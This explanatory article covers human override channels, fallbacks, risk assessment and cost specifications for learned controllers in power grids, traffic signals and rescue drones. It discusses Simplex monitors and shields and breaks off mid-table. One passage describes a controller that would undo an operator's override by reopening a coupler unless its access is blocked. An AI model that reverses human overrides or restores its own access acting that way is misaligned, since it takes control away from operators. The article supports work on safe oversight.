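# Human override, risk assessment and published cost specifications for learned controllers in critical infrastructure

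## Learned controllers in power, traffic and disaster response

A learned controller is a control program that learned its rule for choosing actions from recorded data or in a simulator, whereas engineers wrote the rules for older control programs. Researchers and companies are building learned controllers for power grids, road traffic and disaster response, where a bad decision can cut off electricity, cause a crash or send help to the wrong place. These programs control operational technology, or advise the people who control it. Operational technology is the computers and devices that run physical processes, such as the breakers in a substation or the signals at a junction. Proposals for governing learned controllers include a way for people to override them, a risk assessment specific to the kind of infrastructure, and publication of the cost specification, which defines what the controller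 learns to minimise.

### From thermostat to trained policy

A household thermostat turns the heating on when the room temperature falls below a set point. An engineer wrote that rule, and anyone can check it. A fixed traffic signal plan is even simpler, since it gives the main road a green light for the same number of seconds however much traffic there is.

An optimiser with a known model is easy to confuse with a learned controller, but it uses the system's equations to search for a good answer each time a problem comes up. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes one for high-voltage grids. The program changes switch settings at random, uses simplified equations to calculate the resulting power flows for tens of thousands of candidates per second, then tests a selection with the full equations. Operators get a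 set of proposals in under 15 minutes.

Reinforcement learning does the heavy computation in advance, during training. The program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a score for each, and adjusts its behaviour to improve the total score. The result is a policy, which the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines as a mapping from observed states to control actions. A trained policy responds almost at once, but Westerbeck and colleagues describe this speed as useful in grid situations that match the training data.

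### The mathematics on one power line

The formula that scores outcomes in training is the cost function, and the controller learns to keep the total low. Much of the literature maximises a reward instead, which amounts to the same thing with the sign reversed. Some requirements fit badly into a single score, so engineers put separate limits on other quantities. The usual form for this is the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set out in terms of reward. In terms of cost it reads:

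$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,k_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,m$$

Suppose a single line carries wind power to a town and can safely bear 100 megawatts. The controller acts every quarter of an hour, indexed by $t$. The state $s_t$ is what the controller observes, here the flow that the line would carry if nobody intervened, which is 80 megawatts in calm weather and 110 in strong wind. The action $a_t$ is either to wait or to redispatch, which means paying the wind farm to produce less and a power station near the town to produce more. The cost $c$ is €1,000 for a redispatch and nothing for waiting. The limited quantity $k_1$ equals 1 in a quarter-hour when the line is overloaded and 0 otherwise. It is the only limited quantity, so $m$ is 1, and its limit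 $d_1$ is two overloaded quarter-hours a day.

The policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over random outcomes, mainly the weather, when the controller follows that policy. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, gives later costs less weight. Over one day it can be 1, and the sum then ends after 96 quarter-hours. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action.

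Suppose a day brings eight windy quarter-hours on average, and the limit is an average of two overloads a day. A policy that always waits costs nothing but produces eight overloads, while one that always redispatches costs €8,000 and produces none. The cheapest policy within the limit redispatches in each windy quarter-hour with probability three quarters, which costs €6,000 and produces two overloads on average. The best policy under such constraints may need to choose at random, as Kushwaha and colleagues note, although this looks odd in a control room.

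Many training algorithms find the policy by converting the limit into a price, $\lambda$, added to the cost of every overload. They raise the price while overloads exceed the limit and lower it when overloads are below the limit. In the example, waiting is always cheaper if the price is below €1,000, and redispatching is always cheaper if the price is above that. The price therefore determines whether the controller never acts or always acts, and an outsider who sees only the equipment would not know what the price is.

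The limit also holds only on average. Suppose nineteen days out of twenty are calm and the twentieth brings a storm with forty windy quarter-hours. The average is two a day, so a controller that always waits now satisfies the constraint at no cost, but leaves the line overloaded for ten hours in the storm. Engineers can instead require the limit to hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues call such limits challenging for learning, and engineers often enforce them from outside the controller with a shield, an automatic check that blocks or replaces an unsafe action before it takes effect.

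### How far deployment has gone

The cost of grid congestion explains much of the power sector's interest in learned controllers. Germany spent €2.9 billion on managing congestion in 2024, according to figures that Westerbeck and colleagues cite. Changing the grid's topology by opening and closing switches, so that power takes another route, costs almost nothing by comparison, but the number of possible configurations makes it hard to choose one. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) used a simulated grid of 118 substations, which has a theoretical upper bound of $2^{532}$ configurations. Its learned assistant suggested switching actions in less than a second and left the choice to the operator.

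That work belongs to a line of research that the French grid operator RTE encouraged through a series of open competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) recounts their history. The research is still largely confined to benchmarks. In November 2026, *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) presented a controller for a benchmark from the same family that ranks candidate actions by predicted congestion, curtailment and redispatch costs. The paper treats learned policies as one of several approaches, alongside expert systems and optimisation.

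The AI tools in real control rooms advise human operators. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI-based tools in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. GridOptions offers the control-room staff several plans for relieving congestion expected in the next 24 hours and lists the advantages and drawbacks of each. The staff choose a plan and carry out the switching. GridOptions generates these plans by searching for varied solutions, which makes it closer to the optimiser described above than to a trained policy. It is one of the most prominent cases of AI in a grid control room, but it is probably not a learned controller in the strict sense. The paper describes the use of such tools in control rooms as "still in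 its infancy". In May 2026, planners at two European grid operators were evaluating the program of Westerbeck and colleagues, again with people reviewing its proposals.

Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that on 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file, within 60 days, an inventory of every use of AI in their operations. The uses listed in the report are mostly predicting outages and demand, inspecting equipment and vegetation, and customer service. The order suggests that nobody outside the companies had a full list. According to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026), the US Department of Energy is funding tools to support grid operators in real time.

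In buildings and traffic signals, by contrast, automation acts without anyone approving each change of a light or ventilation setting. Mushkani (2025) writes in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* that automation now steers building heating and cooling, distribution grids and traffic signals. However, automation includes timetables and hand-written adaptive rules as well as learned control, so the statement does not establish how many cities or buildings have handed these tasks to a trained policy. Research on learned signal control is often done only in simulation, as in *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (November 2026).

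Driverless cars must also act without waiting for approval, since no supervisor could approve every steering adjustment. The National Academies list self-driving vehicles, along with traffic control and unmanned aircraft, among the safety-critical applications of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Kushwaha and colleagues give a textbook version in which a policy turns sensor readings into steering and acceleration while a filter keeps a minimum distance from other objects.

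Learned systems in disaster response more often assist people than control operations. *CrisiSense-RAG* (2026) describes a system that estimates damage from social media posts and aerial or satellite imagery, and its impact statement recommends confidence thresholds for human review. *DisasterLex* (2026) describes a tool that answers questions about public disaster data, and explicitly rules out autonomous operational decisions and the generation of evacuation orders. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026) describes Climate RADAR, a design whose recommendations do become actions, such as routing and shelter notifications. The design limits how many people a message can reach, includes points for human approval, and gives staff a period in which they can reverse a change.

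Search drones fall between advising and acting, because a swarm flies and senses by itself but people decide how to respond to what it finds. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on teams of humans and drone swarms, disputes that this division is clean. It argues that sensing and display already determine who appears as a person in need and who appears as a threat. An operator can hardly correct a decision about someone who never appeared on the screen.

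### Why these settings are hard

Failures in a network spread. When a line carries too much current, it heats up and sags, and protection equipment eventually disconnects it. Its power then flows over neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn. Leyli-abadi and colleagues warn that congestion can lead to a large-scale blackout in this way. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) point out in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that other infrastructures depend on electricity and communications, so an initial AI failure can also spread far from where it began.

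Rare events account for much of the risk. The National Academies define safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, so a failure that happens once in decades can outweigh hundreds of small ones. In training, however, a controller encounters mostly ordinary days and almost no disasters. Sharma and Pursiainen write that in genuinely new conditions a system may fail to act, fall back on brittle routines, repeat earlier responses or behave erratically. A good average score in simulation is weak evidence of how a controller will handle rare events unless the simulation includes the kinds of disaster it may face.

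Stopping a controller has consequences. If an operator switches off a grid controller during an overload, the overload remains and the line keeps heating. Grid engineers work with a "last time to decide", the term Mussi, Metelli and colleagues use in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* for the deadline minus the time a remedy needs to take effect. If a line will disconnect at 15:00 and a power station needs 20 minutes to change its output, the last time to decide is 14:40. An operator who halts the controller at 14:50 has stopped it safely in a narrow sense, but the power station can no longer respond in time. The same problem arises on a smaller scale at a road junction, where somebody must decide beforehand what the lights will do without the controller.

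### The three safeguards and who recommends them

An override channel is the set of people, signals, equipment and rules that let a human replace a controller's action or take control from it. A domain-specific risk assessment examines what can go wrong in one kind of infrastructure, how badly and how often, before the controller is deployed. A published cost specification is a full statement of a controller's cost terms, weights, constraints, penalties and time horizon that outsiders can read.

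Human override has the broadest support. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists a mechanism for human intervention, or "emergency stop", among the elements found in definitions of safe reinforcement learning. A 2024 ISO and IEC specification on the controllability of AI systems stresses the transfer of control to people, according to Sharma and Pursiainen's summary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) favours systems that work with humans where wrong decisions can do significant harm. It adds that a "human in the loop", a person who takes direct part in the decision, is often impractical because decisions come too fast or people trust the system too much.

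Risk assessment is long established in safety engineering, and the National Academies describe separate standards for vehicles, railways and aviation. The newer demand is to do the same for AI in each domain. Leyli-abadi and colleagues find that European frameworks for trustworthy AI still need to be more specialised for critical systems. They also name a comprehensive risk assessment as a first step for GridOptions, which was already in use when they wrote.

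Publishing cost specifications has the least support of the three measures. *Ethics2vec* (2025) supplies a premise for it, that every automatic agent in effect minimises some weighted combination of losses and that its users typically do not know the values built into it. But the paper proposes a method for mapping a controller's strategy onto the user's values rather than requiring the operator to disclose the weights.

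Mushkani's proposal comes closest to combining human override, risk assessment and published cost specifications. It lets operators, city officials and a civic board pause a controller, requires an audit before deployment, and has the city issue a public notice when it approves a system. The notice would summarise the rationale, the thresholds that trigger an override and the fallback arrangements, but the proposal does not list the cost function's weights among its contents.

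## What a human override channel is made of

The stop button on a factory robot is one of the simplest override channels. A worker who sees danger presses it, and the robot's motors lose power. A controller that runs part of a power grid or a set of traffic signals needs more than a button, because the lines stay loaded and cars keep arriving after the controller stops.

An override channel for such a system has seven parts. A person needs information about the process and the controller, and a trigger, such as an alarm or a phone call, that prompts them to consider stepping in. They also need the authority to act and a command path that works even when the controller does not. The process needs a fallback state, which is a tested mode of operation it can return to. The channel also has a time limit, after which an override comes too late to help, and a rule for when the controller gets its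 task back and who decides. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, the ISO and IEC specification on controllability covers the transfer of control to people, observation of the system, and checks that people can control it.

### One override on a power grid

Grid operators plan for the loss of any single line or transformer, a rule known as N-1 security. They often enforce it by switching busbar couplers. A busbar is a heavy conductor inside a substation to which lines connect, and a coupler is the switch that joins two busbars. Opening the coupler splits the substation into two electrical halves and reroutes power. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of switching on the Dutch grid.

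Suppose a learned controller is allowed to open and close a coupler that joins two busbars at a substation supplying a town. Lines A and B bring wind power to the first busbar, and lines C and D feed the second. Each line can carry 100 megawatts. With the coupler closed, A and B carry 60 megawatts each, so if A failed and its whole load moved to B, B would carry 120. The controller opens the coupler, and the flow on A and B falls to 45 each. B would now carry only 90 if A failed, but half the town depends on C and D alone.

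At 14:05 a field crew phones the control room. An insulator on line C is damaged, and the crew needs the line disconnected at 14:40. If the coupler is open then, D alone will supply half the town, and one more fault will black out that half. The controller has no input for phone calls, and every loading it can measure is normal. The operator gets both the information and the trigger to act from outside the controller, so an override channel that relied on the controller's own alarms would not have alerted the operator to the problem.

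The operator on shift has authority to take over a single substation without asking a manager. The fallback state is the closed coupler. Groeneveld and colleagues call the configuration with every coupler closed the reference topology and assume that it is always available, but it can still have overloads. Closing the coupler brings back the original problem on A and B, so the operator must also order a redispatch from the wind farm to a power station near the town. The power station needs 20 minutes, so the operator must decide by 14:20. The operator checks the calculation for ten minutes and orders the change at 14:15.

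At 14:38 the operator closes the coupler. The command travels from the control centre's system to the substation without passing through the controller's software, so it would arrive even if that software had crashed. The operator also has to block the controller's access to the coupler. Otherwise the controller would detect the higher flow on A and B, calculate that opening the coupler would reduce it, and undo the override within seconds. The block can be narrow enough to leave the controller in charge of other substations. Leyli-abadi and colleagues ask for this, writing that people should be able to intervene after a fault "with the finest granularity of control".

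The crew finishes at 17:00. The handback rule requires line C to be back in service and the controller's data to show this. The controller then runs in shadow mode for half an hour, during which it receives live data but its commands have no effect on the equipment. If its decisions look sensible, the operator restores its access. If the controller could restore its own access, the operator would have very little control over it.

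### Approval, supervision, shields and shutdown

A human in the loop must approve an action before the system takes it. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and can step in. If the operator is distracted, a system that needs approval does nothing, while a supervised system carries on. Neither is safe in every case. For example, doing nothing about an overloaded line leaves it overloaded.

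Without an override channel, a supervisor cannot change anything. The channel is useful even where people have approved each action, because they approve it based on what they know at the time and may need to respond to what they learn later. In the example, an operator asked at 13:50 whether to open the coupler would probably have agreed, because nobody yet knew about the insulator.

A shield can respond in milliseconds and isn't affected by fatigue. But it covers only the conditions engineers wrote into it, and a shield that checked line loadings would have let the coupler stay open. Full shutdown removes the controller from everything it runs, even if the operator objects to only one of its actions. Shutdown can be the last step of an override if the process has a fallback state. Otherwise, it leaves the equipment in the position the controller last set.

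### Four modes of oversight

Sharma and Pursiainen add two further modes to approval and supervision, and assign tasks in critical infrastructure to each of the four.

| Mode | What people do | Tasks assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated (human out of the loop) | Set safety limits and fallbacks beforehand, with no part in routine operation | Balancing load within milliseconds; stopping cascading electrical failures |
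| Human on the loop | Watch, and interrupt, override or take back control if necessary | Predictive maintenance; steady operation |
| Human in the loop | Approve each high-impact action before it happens | Restoring service; reconfiguring the system |
| Human in command | Set goals, safety limits and the thresholds for escalation | Crisis management; disaster recovery; large failures and cyber-warfare |

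The assignments depend on how quickly an action is needed and how much harm a mistake could do. People are too slow to stop a cascade that spreads in milliseconds, so automation has to do it within limits that engineers have tested. Restoring power after a blackout leaves more time, and a mistake can injure a repair crew or cause a second blackout, so a person approves each step. Opening a busbar coupler is a form of reconfiguration, so under these assignments the controller in the example should have requested approval before opening it.

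Sharma and Pursiainen describe the modes as ideal types that one system may combine or switch between. The scheme is hardest to apply when a system switches modes, because somebody has to recognise each time that the old mode no longer fits. A storm can take a grid from steady operation to a cascade, then to restoration and a political crisis, in one afternoon. Sharma and Pursiainen also base the scheme on standards, law and earlier literature, and do not test whether operators do better under the mode assigned to a task.

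### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes "control" from "oversight", terms that laws and standards often use interchangeably. Control is operational, takes place before or during the system's operation, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight takes place afterwards or belongs to management and policy, and it works by detecting failures, repairing their effects or giving people incentives to avoid future ones. An operator who closes the coupler exercises control, while a manager who reviews the month's overrides or a regulator who demands the records exercises oversight.

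The distinction matters because oversight can prevent harm only through control. Manheim and Homewood give the example of anomaly detection, in which a program alerts a person who then intervenes. If the person cannot intervene, the alert only records the failure. A company could therefore meet a loosely worded duty of "human oversight" with dashboards and audits even if nobody on shift could change what the controller does.

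Manheim and Homewood are also sceptical of putting a person in the loop as a remedy. If someone's job is to approve decisions the system has in effect already made, the approval only makes an automated process look supervised. They contrast this with automated fuel injector pumps, which run too fast for people to oversee. Engineers can control the pumps with fixed limits because they can describe every relevant situation in advance. Nobody can do that for a regional grid in a storm, so human judgement is still needed there, even though it is slow.

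Other researchers count the override as part of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring plus intervening, and divides it into three layers. In the real-time layer people correct single outputs, in the systemic layer developers retrain or redesign the system, and in the compliance layer officials enforce legal and contractual duties. An override channel belongs to the real-time layer, but its records are useful in the systemic one. If operators keep overriding a controller at the same substation, its developers have something to fix. A rule needs to state whether somebody must be able to change the controller's action in time, whichever vocabulary it uses.

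### What the person needs

An override can have all seven parts and still fail because of the person using it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derive four conditions a person must meet to achieve it.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a stop button that does not work, which leaves its user with only a "pseudo-option". A grid operator would have the same problem if the override button sent a request to the controller's software and that software had frozen. Time pressure can also remove causal power, since a button that works for only a fraction of a second is useless to someone who needs two seconds to reach it.

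Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. The operator in the example would lack it if the crew had phoned the maintenance office and nobody had passed the message on, so nobody would press the button even though it worked. Reliable automation can also weaken epistemic access, because people reasonably turn their attention to other work when a system performs well for months. Sterz and colleagues cite psychologists who call the result "learned carelessness".

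Self-control, in their sense, is the ability to choose any of the available actions and then carry it out. Exhaustion or boredom can remove it. Their example is a job watching a fleet of driverless vehicles that is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The operator of a learned grid controller that makes one serious mistake a year has much the same job, and replacing the operator with a more diligent one would not change that.

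The last condition is fitting intentions. The person must want to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due weight. Suppose the shift operator's bonus depends on low redispatch costs. The operator knows about line C and can close the coupler, but that means paying a power station, so the operator takes a chance on line D. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring, where one manager must both prevent unfairness and pick the best candidates. They add that people who must file a report after every override may let a bad decision stand if they doubt they could justify changing it.

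Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility. If an accident happens and the button did not work or the information never arrived, the operator was therefore not responsible for failing to prevent the harm, even if the job description assigned them that duty. Gaube and colleagues warn against giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm, and call this arrangement an illusion of human control.

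The conditions come from conceptual analysis and use vague words such as "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness by arguing that a factory robot and a university admissions program need to meet the conditions to different degrees. That is reasonable for a definition, but an inspector cannot fail a control room for lacking epistemic access until somebody has specified what its operators must know and how soon. The conditions also describe one person, although Sterz and colleagues allow for shared responsibility. In the grid example, the crew had the knowledge, the operator had the power to act, and the phone call connected them.

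### GridOptions: choosing among plans

The Dutch grid operator TenneT uses GridOptions in its control room. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues write in *GridOptions Tool* that the first version covers a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations, where new solar parks have changed the flow of power.

The work starts the evening before, with forecasts of the next day's generation and demand. The program uses simplified equations to calculate line loadings for each permitted configuration, with at most three couplers open, and keeps those that stay within limits for long stretches. It then builds a graph in which each point is a configuration at a given hour and each connection has a penalty, a weighted sum of line loading, switching effort and complexity. The path with the lowest total penalty is a plan for the day. The program repeats the calculation with many random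 sets of weights, so the result doesn't depend on a single judgement about how to trade loading against switching. It groups similar plans, selects 20 to 30, and recalculates them in full with the control room's existing software.

Operators see a table of the plans, with yellow and red marking the hours in which loading passes a warning threshold. They can inspect any hour in detail and use information the program did not have when choosing a plan. Leyli-abadi and colleagues explain that the program offers several plans because a single recommendation that people can only accept or reject encourages them to trust it too much or too little.

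TenneT changed the design to a fixed shortlist of plans because calculating new ones every day took a long time, and operators would have had to understand a set of unfamiliar plans each evening before they could safely use one. Each day the program recalculates how the plans on the list would perform, and about once a month the developers revise the list after reviewing new candidates with the operators. Operators have fewer plans to choose from but can understand them better. Viebahn and colleagues report that relatively simple plans often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. This is good evidence that the plans are useful, but it does not measure how well operators choose among them or how often they spot a bad one.

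Even a careful operator can approve only the plans they are shown. Groeneveld and colleagues compared an evolutionary search, which improves candidate plans by random variation and selection, with an exact method that finds every best trade-off within set limits. On a highly congested day on the Dutch grid, the exact method found plans that the evolutionary search missed, which needed little switching and left no overloads in the simplified calculation. An operator who received only the evolutionary results could not have known that a better plan existed. The study did not compare either method with GridOptions.

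Commands go through ordinary grid equipment, so if GridOptions crashes, operators can work as they did before it was introduced. Some switches cannot be operated remotely, and the interface is designed to mark them because a plan that includes one requires somebody at the substation. The day-ahead schedule leaves time for that, but real-time use would not. Koster (2025) sketches how real-time use might work in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's project with TenneT. In the scenario, a grid element fails, the program reports a severe breach of the security limits, and the operator decides to act immediately. The operator looks at the existing plans, requests a check against a second failure, and specifies the region and a five-minute limit for the calculation. The program returns options with their trade-offs, and the operator picks one. This is a design proposal, but it sensibly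 lets the operator set the time limit.

### Green Light: changing signal timings

Google's Green Light gives traffic engineers similar advice, with far more time to consider it. The project's web page, Google Research's *Green Light*, describes four steps. The program infers a junction's current signal timings from vehicle movements recorded through Google Maps. It models how traffic flows and where it stops, then recommends changes to the city. An engineer accepts or rejects each recommendation on a dashboard and can implement an accepted one in as little as five minutes with the city's existing tools. Google reports the results a few weeks later. The changes are small. GeekWire's *Google's Project Green Light uses AI to improve traffic flow* describes a ten-second adjustment at two intersections in Seattle.

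Green Light is available in over 100 cities. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* reports that engineers in Manchester often ignored its recommendations because they had deliberately set signals to favour buses or to keep drivers out of residential streets. At that stage the program optimised only the number of times cars stop. The engineers objected because they knew of goals that were missing from its calculation, and more data about car movements would not have supplied those goals.

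Seattle accepted one recommendation and later reversed it because the change "did not result in a net benefit". The reversal is closer to an override than Manchester's refusals, since the new timing was already running. The fallback state was the old timing plan, which the city knew from experience. But the information part of the channel is slow if engineers depend on a report that arrives weeks later, and a poor timing could delay people until then.

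Changes made by people need the same follow-up. Google researchers examined real changes to signal plans at more than 9,900 intersections in ten cities over 40 days, and many of the changes increased delay, according to the summary on Google Research's page. An engineer's approval is therefore weak evidence that a change is good. The City of Boston's *Project Green Light* reports that the traffic management centre reviews the suggestions. This review is a useful filter, but somebody still has to measure the results on the street.

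The evidence from Green Light also comes from favourable conditions. According to Scientific American, Google chose test intersections without complications such as crossing bus and bike lanes or heavy pedestrian use. The signals then run on a fixed plan that belongs to the city, so nobody has to overrule a program during a traffic jam. A learned controller that changed the lights every few seconds would need all seven parts of an override channel, and Green Light's record is little evidence of how well engineers would use them.

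### A drone that loses its radio link

Suppose rescuers control a search drone over a flooded town through the mobile network. If the water reaches the equipment that powers the masts, the same flood that made the drone necessary cuts off both the operator's video and the path for commands. A second link would help only if the flood could not disable it too.

Engineers can prepare for this by programming the drone to hover, land or fly home after, say, 30 seconds without a signal. This lost-link rule is control in Manheim and Homewood's sense, established before the event, and it works more like a shield than a human override. An override applies somebody's knowledge of the present situation to what the system does next. The person who wrote the rule could not know whether the drone would be above an empty field or above a family on a roof when the signal stopped, and the rule treats both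 alike.

Sharma and Pursiainen's assignments have the same problem. For transport systems, which they say include drones, they recommend supervision in routine operation and human approval or human command in emergencies. But people can't approve a drone's actions once the link is lost. For robots in space or under the sea, where they expect communication delays, they recommend full automation or supervision for routine work and leave strategic choices about the mission to people. A drone out of contact over a flood is more like the undersea robot. People can still command it by deciding before take-off where it may search, how low it may fly, which airspace it must leave to helicopters and how long it may continue alone.

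The drone therefore has an override channel only while the link works. A rescue service that records the whole flight as "human on the loop" is wrong about the minutes without a link, when the drone was fully automated and nobody could have stepped in. The service has to decide before take-off whether it trusts the drone to fly and search unsupervised. If it does not, the search has to end when the link is lost, even if people are still waiting on roofs.

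## What control reverts to after an override

A drone falls if its motors stop, so a rescue service cannot respond to a lost radio link by switching them off. Switching off the control of a grid or junction is also unsafe, because power or traffic keeps flowing through it. Someone must therefore build and test another way of running the process before the learned controller goes into service.

### Fallbacks for grids, junctions and drones

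On a grid, the fallback can be a rule-based dispatch that survives the loss of any one component. Dispatch means deciding how much each power station produces. In the earlier substation example, with the coupler closed, line A or B would carry 120 megawatts if the other failed. A simple rule is to reduce the wind farm's output until one line could carry the whole flow. Cutting 20 megawatts leaves 50 on each line, so if one failed, the other would carry 100, which is its limit. A power station near the town makes up the difference at a higher price. Operators can check this rule by hand, but they have to keep recalculating the dispatch while the learned controller runs, because settings that are secure on a calm night may fail on a windy evening.

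A junction needs two fallbacks because it can fail in two ways. If the lamps and switches work and only the learned timing is bad, the signals can return to a fixed-time plan that the city's engineers already know. If the signals are unreliable, they can flash red in every direction, which American drivers treat as a stop sign. Drivers then take turns, which is safe but slow, so long queues can form on a busy road.

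Every response a drone can make to a lost link has limits. Hovering gives the link time to recover but drains the battery. Returning needs a clear route and enough charge, so a drone eight minutes from base cannot return on seven minutes of battery. The drone can always come down where it is, but over a flood that means losing it. A fallback works only from some situations, so a safe design has to switch to it while the process is still in one of them.

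### The conflict monitor in a traffic cabinet

Traffic engineers already use a device, the conflict monitor, that forces a fallback without relying on the signal controller. It sits in the cabinet beside a junction, along with the controller and the switches that power the lamps. The monitor checks the signals going to the lamps, so it can catch a fault in the controller, a broken switch or bad wiring. If two crossing roads both get a green light, it triggers relays that disconnect the lamps from their normal switches and connect them to a flasher, which turns them on and off.

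Washington State's transport department (WSDOT) has a test method for the monitor that comes with each of its signal cabinets. In Texas, TxDOT's *Flashing Operation* recommends red in every direction after a malfunction. During maintenance, it also allows flashing yellow on the main road and red on the side road if the main road has much more traffic.

A city could put a learned controller behind an ordinary conflict monitor and be fairly confident that it would not show green to crossing traffic for long. But the monitor does not check whether the timing is sensible. A controller that held a side street on red for ten minutes would produce no conflict, so an engineer would have to notice the queue and restore the fixed-time plan. The monitor also reacts only after a bad signal has appeared, which is acceptable for traffic lights because it can correct them almost at once. On a power grid,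 the override has to happen before a line disconnects.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

The Simplex architecture is a design for switching earlier. Engineers proposed it in 1994 as a way to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. It pairs the complex controller with a simpler one that engineers trust, and adds a monitor that chooses between them. With a learned controller, each cycle runs as follows:

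1. The trusted part of the system reads the sensors and sends the readings to the learned controller, which proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. If the trusted controller could still recover from that state, the command goes to the equipment.
4. If it could not, the trusted controller takes over, and keeps control until the process is well inside the region from which recovery is possible.

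The prediction has to cover at least the time the fallback takes to work. The power station in the substation example needs 20 minutes, so a monitor that predicts only five minutes ahead could approve a command that leaves too little time for redispatch.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, built this design on a single computer chip. A hypervisor, software that divides one computer into separate virtual machines, isolates the learned controller, which runs under Linux, from the monitor, the trusted controller and the connections to the motors. Code that crashes or is attacked on the Linux side therefore can't command the motors directly.

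Their first test used a pendulum balanced upright on a rotating arm. It is a good small model of infrastructure because cutting the power makes it fall. The state $x$ consists of two angles and two speeds, and the monitor calculates an instability index, $x^{\top}Px$. The matrix $P$ comes from an analysis of the trusted controller, which can bring the pendulum back upright from any state with an index below 1. The monitor switches to the trusted controller when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the learned one only when the index has fallen to 0.1. This gap stops the two controllers from alternating rapidly. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the learned controller began to lose control of it, the trusted one restored its balance, and the learned one then took over again.

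The monitor also treats a late response as a fault. The control cycle lasts 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured exchanges with the learned controller took 3.98 milliseconds, just within the limit.

However, the pendulum's monitor checks only the present state and omits the prediction in step 2. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee needs this prediction, since one bad command could carry the pendulum past the point of recovery before the next check. They omitted it because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. They saw no such failure in their experiments. Their results are good evidence that the switching works but do not establish the guarantee that makes Simplex attractive for infrastructure.

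The second test used a small rover in a corridor. Its monitor uses laser distance measurements and does not use the camera. As the rover nears an obstacle, the trusted side limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stops it. A person must acknowledge the stop before the learned controller can resume. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop began within a tenth of a second. In a simulated attack, they doubled the learned controller's top speed, and the trusted side slowed the rover near the walls so that it still finished the course. They kept the side safety margins small because wider ones would have stopped the rover too often in a two-metre corridor.

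Putting both controllers on one chip saves space and power, which matters on a drone, but a failed chip or power supply would disable both at once. Substations and traffic cabinets have room for separate hardware.

### Shields

While Simplex temporarily replaces the whole controller, a shield intervenes only in individual actions. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) calculates an action's risk as the probability that a safety rule will be broken within a set number of steps, even if the system takes the safest available action at every later step. The shield blocks an action if its risk exceeds a threshold that the user chooses.

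In their example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. If the vehicle keeps its speed, it reaches position 5 without hitting anything, but from there even braking leads to a collision within two steps. A shield that looked only one step ahead would have allowed the move.

In some states, every action exceeds the shield's risk threshold. A shield needs a fallback for these states, such as a preset braking or landing action. Rieder and colleagues, who call such states dangerous, designed their shield to permit only the least risky action available. A shield's risk figures are only as accurate as the environment model used to calculate them.

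Operators may also struggle to understand why a shield blocked an action, since shields are often large lookup tables. Rieder and colleagues generate short decision trees that show the reason, for instance that the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. This would help an operator judge whether to trust the shield or override it too.

### A shield on a simulated grid

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, April 2026) combines a learned policy with a shield on a simulated power grid. Malik trained the policies on a small benchmark grid with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that adjusts a policy directly in small steps. The ordinary, or "flat", policy chooses low-level grid actions itself. In the two-level design, a learned policy chooses from a short list of switching actions, and a lower layer carries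 them out. According to the appendix, the options are doing nothing or disconnecting any single line.

Before an action takes effect, the shield simulates the grid one step ahead and calculates each line's loading as a fraction of its limit. It rejects the action if any line would exceed the threshold. In the main text, the shield usually uses a threshold of 1 and searches for the closest safe alternative, but in the appendix it uses 0.98 and replaces the rejected action with doing nothing. The paper does not make clear which fallback produced the results.

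Each run lasted at most 200 steps and ended early if the grid collapsed. The results were:

| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Shield interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, normal conditions | Flat policy | 164.3 | 0.92 | Not given |
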